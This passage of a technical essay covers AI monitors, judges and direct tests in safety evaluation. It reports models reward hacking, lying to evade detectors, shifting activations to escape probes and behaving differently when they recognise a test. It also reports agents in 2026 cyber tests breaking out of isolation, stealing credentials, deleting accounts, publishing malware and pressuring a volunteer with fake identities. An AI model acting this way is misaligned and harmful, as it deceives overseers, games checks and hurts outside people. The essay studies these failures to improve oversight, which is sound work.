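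In the post's example, the monitor flags 60 per cent of checkpoints and the developer assumes that at most 10 per cent are undetected schemers. At least 30 per cent are then aligned, and *R* must be at least 3.

| | Aligned | Detectable schemer | Undetected schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training against the monitor | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| After, with *R* = 0.5 | 60% | 0 | 40% |
| After, with *R* = 1 | 75% | 0 | 25% |
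| After, with *R* = 3 | 90% | 0 | 10% |

The more checkpoints the monitor flags for scheming, the more training has to generalise. If it flagged only 10 per cent and 80 per cent were aligned, an *R* of 1.125 would be enough. The criterion is deliberately cautious. Even at *R* = 1, training raises the chance of an aligned model from 30 to 75 per cent, but the post's priority is avoiding undetectable schemers. According to the post, a developer might train anyway if other safeguards could contain an undetected schemer, or if even a detectable one would be disastrous.

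A reader commented on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* that rejecting each model the monitor flags and restarting training, with independent draws, gives exactly the *R* = 1 result. The threshold of 3 therefore applies to a developer who would otherwise keep whatever model came out, even a detectable schemer. For a developer who would otherwise discard flagged models and start again, training against the monitor gives a lower chance of an undetected schemer whenever *R* is above 1. It also avoids the restarts, with which each accepted model would take an average of 2.5 runs here. In the judge example, training that makes the judge useless has an *R* of about 0.1, because the ratio of safe to unsafe candidates among those that pass falls from 9.5:1 to 1:1.

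Nobody can reliably measure *R* in advance. The post suggests building several monitors with unrelated errors, training against some and checking with the others, but it warns that the result may not hold in situations the monitors do not cover.

### Experiments that change how the proxy is used

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving the task. With no monitor, all ten runs ended up exploiting the loophole. The monitor was either a language-model judge or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The researchers compared two uses of the same monitors, subtracting a penalty from the reward of each flagged sample and *screening* flagged samples out of the training update.

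Most runs still learned to cheat under ordinary penalties from either monitor. Screening with the probe stopped the model from shifting its activations to avoid detection, but cheating that the probe had missed from the start still spread. Screening with the judge brought no benefit. A cheat that gets through screening earns the full reward, so later samples contain more cheats like it, which is the problem of descent from survivors. The experiment therefore does not test the rejection argument, which concerns finished models drawn independently.

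Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating. With the probe, however, they were also associated with somewhat more shifting of activations, and in the strongest setting 40 per cent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors whose errors were random, so the model had no pattern to exploit. At accuracies of 70 and 90 per cent, these did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. The 90 per cent version worked because cheating scored less on average than honest attempts. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points and lost 3 when flagged, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt averaged about 1.25, even though it solved the problem only about 35 per cent of the time and the monitor sometimes flagged it wrongly.

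Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, show how much it matters whether a model can search for a detector's weak spots. They used a lie detector to label pairs of truthful and deceptive replies. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies at random, a lie scores 2 − 3*t* on average, so a truthful reply scores higher whenever *t* is above one third.

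Cundy and Gleave trained some models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new replies and a reward model fitted to the labels scores them. When the detector caught fewer than roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the lies in the original data, these models lied in more than 85 per cent of their replies. That is far above one third, because the models found lies that the detector was likely to miss. They trained other models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses only the fixed pairs and so gave the models much less chance to find such lies. These models lied less than 25 per cent of the time at realistic detection rates.

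Using a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point also helped. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90 per cent of replies, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. The starting models had been trained to be honest, so staying close to them favoured honesty. The same penalty would preserve any fault in the starting model.

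A proxy that is good for selection can also be a poor training signal for reasons unrelated to deception. Razin and colleagues show that training on an accurate reward model can be slow. They also prove that a reward model that ranks every reply correctly is always optimal for best-of-*n* selection, because it picks the same reply as the true score would. *RePro* (2025), which trains a model to rewrite web pages as training data for other models, found a similar mismatch in practice. The classifier that was best at selecting existing pages was not a suitable reward for the rewriting model, and the quality measure used as the reward instead was no better than that classifier at selecting pages.

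Training on a monitor can succeed when developers improve both the monitor and the training problems. On a medical-advice task in which the model learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses, Wong and colleagues made the monitor more sensitive, made the training problems easier, and used either a stronger judge or screening with a probe. Both versions reduced this behaviour by 22 to 23 percentage points compared with training without a monitor, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. On a task where the model invented biographical facts, the improved judge reduced the behaviour by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9.

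### Keeping some proxies out of training

Another comment on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* objects that training against a monitor makes it useless for measurement, which is acceptable only if developers have other measurement tools with different weaknesses. A reply argues that training is still reasonable for frequent failures that each do little harm, since observing the same failure repeatedly is of little use.

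*HACKTRACE* (2026) penalised an 8-billion-parameter model whenever a simple text classifier judged that it had cheated on a programming task. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14, worse than guessing, because it now tended to rate honest solutions as more suspicious than cheats. Cheating returned to 46 per cent of the training solutions that passed the visible tests. The paper's own detector, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96 per cent of the cheats.

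That detector also worked well as a training penalty at one strength. In six paired runs, cheating fell to zero late in training, compared with 51 per cent under a penalty based on the model's reports about itself. At half that strength, the detector did worse than the other penalty. A developer who trains on the better detector would need a different one to check the result.

A proxy kept out of training can still mislead if it shares the weaknesses of the proxy used in training. After Wong and colleagues trained models against one judge, that judge's accuracy had fallen by 43 per cent in three of the runs. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 per cent on the same runs. Developers who divide proxies between training and checking should therefore compare the proxies' errors, and a different type of detector may be a better check than another language model.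 *Why “training against scheming” is hard* recommends checking on a broader range of situations than those used in training, including one very different set that developers use only once, at the end.

Developers can also refit a proxy while training on it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models that complied with harmful requests, using probes as the only safety signal. With fixed probes, the models' activations soon shifted out of the range the probes could detect, but the models stayed harmful. When the researchers updated the probes after each training step, harmful compliance fell substantially and general ability changed little. The updates reused the same 1,500 labelled replies and only recomputed the activations, so they needed no new grading, unlike the refreshed proxies in Ye and Benton's experiments. After training, newly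 fitted probes detected harmfulness about as well as before. However, an automated judge produced the harmfulness scores, and the trained models often avoided harm by misreading the request, for example by answering a question about bombs with a harmless recipe.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested whether probes remain reliable after a milder form of training. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote five replies to each prompt. Either a text classifier or probes picked out the least and most toxic replies, and the model was trained on these pairs with DPO. Before training, 23 per cent of the model's replies were toxic.

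| What chose the pairs | Toxic replies after training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of newly fitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Training on probes damaged later detection less than training on the text classifier did, which the researchers had not expected. The evidence is weak because each row is a single run and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts. The comparison of toxicity rates also favours the text classifier, because it was used to measure the final toxicity. It also supplied the probes' labels, so every column of the table would miss any kind of toxicity it overlooks.

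## Where direct evaluation falls short

A developer who trains a model using one detector can check the result with another, but only a direct test can show whether both detectors miss the same failures. Direct tests also have serious weaknesses. They miss rare failures, become less informative as developers reuse them, and may record behaviour that a model shows only when tested. In 2026, several tests also harmed outside organisations.

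### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If a configuration fails on a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* runs without a failure, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. A direct evaluation in the running example has 400 attacks, so even if it finds no failures, the failure rate could still be 0.75 per cent, or 7,500 failures in a million similar attacks.

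Comparing two configurations takes far more runs. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each configuration needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs. For rates of 2 and 1 per cent, that is about 2,300. The last column of the table uses the running example's price of $5 per attack.

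| Failure rate | Runs without a failure needed to rule it out | Runs per configuration to tell it from double the rate | Cost of those runs per configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 430 | $2,200 |
| 1% | 300 | 2,300 | $11,600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 23,500 | $118,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 235,000 | $1.2 million |

Real failures also cluster, so repeating one test reveals little about failures in other tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. Four of the six came from the same exercise, so even many runs of the other exercises could have missed those four.

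A judge makes it much cheaper to look for rare failures. The judge in the audit of 1,050 prompt-reply pairs caught 86 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of harmless ones. Suppose it reads 3,500 replies and people check only the 100 or so that it flags. If none of those is harmful, the failure rate is below 3/(0.86 × 3,500), or 0.1 per cent. This costs about $600, whereas having people grade 3,000 attacks costs $15,000.

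However, the judge's 86 per cent catch rate comes from common failures. If the judge catches only a tenth of the rare ones, the same result shows only that the failure rate is below 0.86 per cent. The developer would need examples of rare failures to measure how many the judge catches. A surrogate model would not help either, because at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, two-thirds of 400-attack evaluations show no failures, and the developer would be fitting the surrogate mostly to zeros.

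### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test without failures can still be informative, because some requests come closer to causing a failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this with a request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probability among many more requests.

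They convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Extreme-value theory suggests that, at high scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above ψ often falls along a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that one request in *n* exceeds, the line implies

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

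where *c* and *k* come from the fit. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The power of ten has shrunk from −6 to −4, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by two-thirds. The forecast is then about 0.2 per cent for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.7 per cent for the worst of 100,000.

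In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 of these requests to forecast results for up to 90,000 others, or more when estimating the total risk. To keep costs down, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword. They compared their method with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into factors, so a factor of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

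| What they forecast | Error of their method | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 requests | 20 times | 320 times |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average error was calculated over the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000. Most of these large errors probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline.

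Forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. Forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and in 75 per cent of cases the method correctly predicted when that probability would exceed one half.

Sampling replies in this way depends on a cheap proxy. In the running example, grading 100 replies to each of 1,000 requests would cost $500,000 with human graders but $2,500 with the judge. However, if the judge wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless replies, a completely safe request would appear to have an elicitation probability of about 3 per cent. The forecast uses only the ten highest scores, which are the most likely to include such mistakes, so it could extrapolate the judge's errors.

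Jones and colleagues also applied the method to 100,000 system prompts, using multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. Estimates of the share of prompts that would make the model choose the misaligned answer were typically off by a factor of 11. Errors of that size may be acceptable when deciding whether a risk needs attention, but they would hide a twofold difference between two configurations. The experiments also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to the model.

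Forecasting has a clear advantage over counting failures. When the failure rate is far below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of samples, the count is almost always zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the count therefore cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

### Using the same test again and again

A developer can save money by running the same 400 attacks on every new configuration. But if each result influences the next change, the configurations gradually fit those particular attacks. This is *adaptive overfitting*, and it can mislead a developer much more than picking the best of several finished candidates.

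Suppose a developer tests a filter on 400 fixed requests, half of them harmful. The developer has 200 rules that decide by coin flip whether to block each request, so every rule is right half the time on new requests. By luck, the best of them will be right on about 57 per cent of the test requests. Now the developer reverses every rule that scored below 50 per cent and combines all 200 by majority vote. With *k* rules and *n* requests, the combined filter's expected test accuracy is about

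Φ(√(2*k*/(π*n*)))

which is 71 per cent here. Each rule has a lucky advantage of about two percentage points on these 400 requests, and the vote adds up those advantages. On new requests, the filter is still right only half the time.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to reuse a test safely. The developer works freely with one set of attacks, while only an algorithm called Thresholdout can access a second set, the *holdout*. For each configuration, Thresholdout compares the average scores on the two sets. If they are close, it confirms only that the developer's own figure holds up. If they differ too much, it returns a value with noise added. The developer therefore learns very little about the individual attacks in the holdout.

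The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of attacks in the holdout, *n*, as long as the number of overfitted configurations the developer submits grows no faster than *n*². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit on overfitted submissions as the method's main restriction. These are growth rates, so they do not imply that a holdout of 400 attacks would remain reliable after 160,000 overfitted submissions. Thresholdout also does not make a small test more precise.

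A second algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers, such as whether a configuration meets a required score. After *k* answers, at most 2^*k* possible histories could have shaped the developer's next choice. If a check on fresh attacks would mislead the developer with probability β, a check after *k* answers does so with probability at most 2^*k* × β. Ten answers therefore multiply the risk by up to 1,024. But if no more than three of 200 configurations fail the check, the number of possible histories is only about 1.3 million instead of 2²⁰⁰. A test therefore reveals less, and can be reused more times, when most of its results match what the developer expected.

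These guarantees assume that the attacks are independent draws from one source. Human red-teamers break that assumption when they learn from earlier rounds, although their new attacks make it harder to overfit to old ones. The holdout protects against luck in the choice of attacks, but it cannot correct a test that covers the wrong situations. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic says its testing before release did not reveal how serious its models' misbehaviour could be. It had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that had no solution within the permitted targets.

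Using a learned proxy for routine decisions can help preserve a direct test. When a learned judge screens 200 configurations, the developer uses the direct test 29 times instead of 200. But the developer then optimises against the judge instead, and needs separate attacks to train it. If the judge's training labels come from the holdout, tuning against the judge indirectly fits the configurations to the holdout.

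### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run.

If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, a true failure rate of 5 per cent would measure as 4.9 per cent at the start of such a run and 4.0 per cent at the end. This apparent 0.9-point improvement is more than half the spread between configurations in the running example. A developer selecting for low failure rates would therefore favour configurations that recognise tests better.

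Models can also behave worse when they treat a situation as artificial. Anthropic recreated parts of the 2026 incidents in a simulation. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. The two newer models took such actions only after their output described the environment as simulated, which it was. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30 per cent figure to real situations, where the rate could be lower or higher.

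A model's statements about its situation are also weak evidence of whether it has recognised a test. During one real incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs one at a time, were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system. When researchers edited the record to make the target look more real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted in much the same way, stopping only when given unambiguous evidence. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic first accepted the model's stated belief as genuine, but later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

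To make tests more realistic, researchers try restarting a model from a chosen point in the record of a real incident and observing what it does next. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports results that Anthropic and AISI published on 23 October 2026. From one such point, Mythos 5 began attacking a real software project in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued after being told the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

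Replays can also show when good behaviour was lucky. In one incident, an unreleased Anthropic model stopped after identifying its target as real, but it stopped in only about 5.5 per cent of replays from that point. Other models are harder to assess this way because they have to continue from actions they did not take. Many of Anthropic's replays covered only the next step, so they are weak evidence of how a model would behave over a whole task.

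A judge that reads test transcripts sees only what the model did during the test, so it has the same problem as the test. The model's reasoning can also mislead the judge. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The same monitors caught the other incidents, and Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably detected the behaviour.

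A proxy could avoid the problem if developers used it to monitor ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. It can cover enough material to do this. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of transcripts.

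### Tests that cause harm

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls that isolated them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained login credentials and some private data, and copied private evaluation material into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

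The test encouraged this behaviour. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Most agents already had the secret answer but continued the attack because they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so continuing did not raise their scores.

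The incidents at Anthropic happened because test environments that should have been offline had internet access. In the exercise that accounted for four of the six runs, the model entered a company's database, read several hundred rows of real data and deleted a user account. In another, it published malicious software that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

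AISI, by contrast, had given its agents internet access to make the test realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, the software project attack that researchers later replayed, the agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of its security alert and found no evidence of lasting harm.

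Several developers can depend on the same faulty test. The firm Irregular supplied the environments in Anthropic's incidents. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* describes a similar configuration error in an Irregular test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, after which the model broke into a real website.

More cases came to light in October. Aryan's (2026) *AI agents accessed Indian firms' records without authorisation* reports that AI companies told India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, that their agents had reached live systems at several Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The agents read business records, including personal data, and none of the organisations noticed. The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents accessed confidential Indian business records, CERT-In says* adds that the agency did not name the companies or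 organisations. Evaluations that don't test hacking ability can carry this danger too. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events that month in which agents in an outside firm's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, without accessing private data.

Tuning increases the risk of unauthorised action during testing because it requires many runs. If a developer ran a test like AISI's ten times on each of 30 configurations, and agents misbehaved at the same rate as in AISI's test, about 25 of the 300 runs would involve unauthorised action. At the rate in Anthropic's review (six in 141,006), the expected number would be about 0.01. The risk therefore depends heavily on the model, the exercise and the precautions.

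Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, including those it ran itself, so direct results were unavailable during the halt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says internal and external evaluations had resumed under new rules. By default, tests now run without internet access. Evaluators must confirm that a task is solvable, tell the model which targets are off limits, and use a live monitor that can end the run.

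Some of these precautions also change what a test measures. When Anthropic replayed the database incident, Claude Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of cases. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden reduced this to about 23 per cent, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Including such an instruction in every test makes testing much safer, but evaluators can no longer see what the model does when the user forgets to set limits.

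A judge does not remove this danger, because the agent must act before the judge can score it. A reduced test lowers the number of risky runs, and a simulator that only imitates the outside world prevents real damage but is somewhat less realistic. A surrogate avoids running the configurations it rules out, although its training data still comes from real tests. Some search methods are designed to avoid unsafe trials altogether.

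Learned proxies can also act as safeguards during a direct test. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. During training, Anthropic uses a modified version designed not to reward the model for evading detection.

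## Procedures that combine proxies with direct tests

A developer can use a judge to decide which configurations to test directly, use the direct results to choose among them, and keep one direct test out of the search altogether. For the 200 configurations in the running example, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Set aside money for a final direct test on new attacks that nobody uses during the search.
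2. Have the judge score all 200 configurations, then directly test eight chosen at random and compare the two sets of results.
3. Rank the untested configurations by judge score.
4. Directly test the ten leaders and two others chosen at random.
5. Refit the judge to the human verdicts collected so far, and score every configuration again.
6. Directly test the four new leaders and one random other. Repeat steps 5 and 6 while money remains, but stop when a round's leaders do no better on direct tests than the previous round's leaders.
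7. Choose the configuration with the best direct results and run the reserved test on it once.

| What the developer pays for | Cost | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved test of 1,200 attacks | $6,000 | $54,000 |
| Judge scores for 200 configurations | $2,000 | $52,000 |
| Direct tests of eight random configurations | $16,000 | $36,000 |
| Direct tests of ten leaders and two random others | $24,000 | $12,000 |
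| New judge scores after refitting | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Direct tests of four new leaders and one random other | $10,000 | $0 |

Using 11 of the search's 25 direct tests on random configurations barely reduces the expected gain. If the judge has ρ = 0.6 and each direct test has the sampling error of 400 attacks, choosing the best of 14 leaders gives an expected gain of about 2.2 standard deviations, almost the same as choosing the best of 29. The other 15 leaders have lower judge scores, and because the tests are noisy, including them mostly adds configurations that win by luck. The chosen configuration would fail about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 5 per cent.

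When applying the stopping rule in step 6, the developer should compare group averages, because the best single result in any round is partly luck. Even the average of four tests can easily shift by more than half a percentage point by chance, so a second round can confirm only a fairly large gain. If the first ten leaders do no better than the random configurations, the developer can stop using the judge and spend the remaining $12,000 on further attacks against the best few.

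With 1,200 attacks, a configuration that fails 1.7 per cent of the time would typically get a 95 per cent interval of about 1.0 to 2.4 per cent. If that result is not good enough, the developer should not test the runners-up in turn on the same attacks, because each detailed result makes the reserved test less independent of the search.

### What a small check can show

The eight random tests reveal little about ρ. For *n* paired results with a measured correlation *r*, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

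tanh(artanh *r* ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3))

If *r* = 0.6, the 95% confidence interval is 0.31 to 0.79 for 30 pairs, which would use the whole budget, and −0.18 to 0.92 for eight pairs. Narrowing it to about ±0.1 would take roughly 160 direct tests and cost $320,000. The measured correlation is also too low on average, because the direct results contain sampling error. For a judge with a true ρ of 0.6, the measured correlation would be about 0.49 if the direct tests used 400 attacks.

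The same eight tests provide much more information about the judge's verdicts on single replies. At a 5 per cent failure rate, about 160 of the 3,200 human verdicts are "harmful". If the judge flags 86 per cent of those replies, the interval for the share it flags runs from about 81 to 91 per cent, or somewhat wider if failures cluster within configurations. The developer can therefore detect a judge that misses half of all harmful replies before using it to screen anything.

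After step 4, the developer can compare the ten leaders with the ten random configurations. If ρ is 0.6, the leaders should fail about 3.2 per cent of the time and the random configurations about 5 per cent. This difference of 1.8 points is a little over twice its standard error, so it is better evidence that the judge is useful than a correlation calculated from the ten random configurations alone. If the difference is near zero, or the leaders fail more often, the developer has reason to distrust the ranking.

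### Agreement among the leaders

A judge can agree well with direct tests across the whole field and still be poor at ranking the leaders, because they all have similar judge scores. If *s* is the spread of judge scores among the leaders as a share of the spread in the whole field, and the scores are jointly normal, the correlation among the leaders is

ρ*s*/√(1 − ρ² + ρ²*s*²)

For the top ten of 200, *s* is about 0.37, so a correlation of 0.6 falls to about 0.27.

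*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured a similar gap using a judge that picked the best of four replies to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between replies to the same prompt. The judge achieved 21 per cent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have produced.

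Part of the problem was the judge's coarse scale, which gave two replies the same score in 67 per cent of comparisons. When Landesberg had the judge compare two replies directly instead of scoring each one, the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21 to 61 per cent. A developer could likewise have a judge directly compare the leading candidates' replies to the same attacks.

Correlation also doesn't detect constant errors, such as a judge scoring every answer one point too high. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 language-model judges with human graders and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80. Only 27 of those also passed a test of whether they agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. Agreement matters when a developer uses a judge to decide whether a configuration meets a limit, because a constant error can change the decision.

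### Fresh labels from the leaders

Refitting trains the judge on human verdicts about the replies it has started to score highly, as Ye and Benton did with their refreshed proxies. If Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula for fresh labels holds, going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, which takes two extra rounds instead of one. With money for 25 direct tests, two or three rounds are reasonable.

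The refitted judge should still train on verdicts from the random configurations. If it trains only on verdicts from the leaders, it may become worse at detecting the obvious failures that the leaders no longer produce, and then rank bad configurations highly in the next round. The developer also needs to check the new judge on results it was not trained on, which the tests in step 6 provide. Fresh labels can't help with harm that the graders overlook, such as a hidden flaw in plausible code, because the judge learns to make the same mistake.

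### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Another way to limit a judge's errors is to train several and be suspicious where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores *R*₁ to *R*_N of *N* reward models:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score, min *R*_i
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

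The last two rules are pessimistic because they lower a reply's score when the models disagree. The table shows all three rules applied to three invented replies, with λ = 0.5.

| Reply | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reply | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Reply that exploits one model | 3, 3, 3, 3, 8 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
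| Reply that exploits all five | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The mean ranks the reply that exploits one model above the sound reply. Both pessimistic rules correct this, but no rule rejects the reply that exploits all five models.

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label training data, then reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five proxies of 44 million parameters each on the same data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. In best-of-*n* selection with up to 12,500 replies, the two pessimistic rules showed no over-optimisation, while the mean eventually did. The final gold score was up to about 75 per cent higher than the average for a single proxy. Without the reversed labels, the improvement was about 30 per cent.

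In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it. Coste and colleagues therefore added the usual KL penalty, which replaces the reward *R* for a reply with

*R* − β log(π/π₀)

where π is the probability that the tuned model gives the reply and π₀ is the starting model's probability. With a pessimistic ensemble, a weight β of 0.01 prevented over-optimisation without a notable loss. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, twenty times as large, which held the model so close to its starting point that the gold score suffered.

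These results probably overstate how well ensembles work. The reversed labels were random, so models with different starting values could make different mistakes about them. If human graders consistently prefer confident replies, every model in the ensemble learns that preference, and the models won't disagree about it. Running five models also takes more memory and computing time than running one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty from a single reward model instead.

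### When the members share an error

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models work better when their members come from separate pretraining runs than when they differ only in fine-tuning. Both kinds outperformed single reward models. But even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors.

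A formula shows how quickly extra judges stop helping. Suppose each of *N* judges has errors with standard deviation *s*, and the errors of any two have a correlation τ. The variance of the mean error is then

*s*²(τ + (1 − τ)/*N*)

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. An ensemble of *N* judges is equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)τ) independent judges, which cannot exceed 1/τ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that ensembles of four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a τ of about 0.56, at which a hundred judges would be equivalent to fewer than two. The true number of equivalent judges may be a little higher, because the study used another learned model as its standard of quality, and that model's errors look like errors that all the judges share.

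Afrin and Shihab also prove that judge scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge rates replies with an apology one point too high. The scores would be identical if apologies really made replies one point better, so no statistic of the scores can distinguish the two cases. Disagreement between judges measures only the errors they don't share. The developer therefore needs outside evidence, such as the human verdicts in steps 2, 4 and 6.

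In their own selection experiment, five judges scored 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct one for 10 per cent of the problems, although 37 per cent had at least one correct answer. Averaging did about three percentage points better than a typical single judge, and none of the more elaborate rules, including the two pessimistic ones, clearly beat it. The small number of answers may explain the difference from the results of Coste and colleagues, who searched through thousands of replies. A reply that fools one reward model is much easier to find among that many. The model that wrote the answers was also weak, and only 3 per cent of its answers were correct.

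Large models from different developers can share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, yet their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

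Pessimism can also fail when the members do disagree, because the amount of disagreement may not indicate how wrong they are. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work that found only a weak relation between disagreement and error in language reward models. When the relation is weak, a very pessimistic rule mostly penalises unusual replies, including good ones.

A KL limit does not depend on detecting errors, but it applies to an average over prompts, which can stay low despite a rare, serious change. Suppose tuning makes a model always comply with a kind of request that it previously granted once in a thousand attempts. The divergence on such a request is about 6.9 nats. If one prompt in a thousand is of this kind, the average rises by only 0.007 nats, which is too small an increase for any practical limit to prevent.

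### Safety as a constraint

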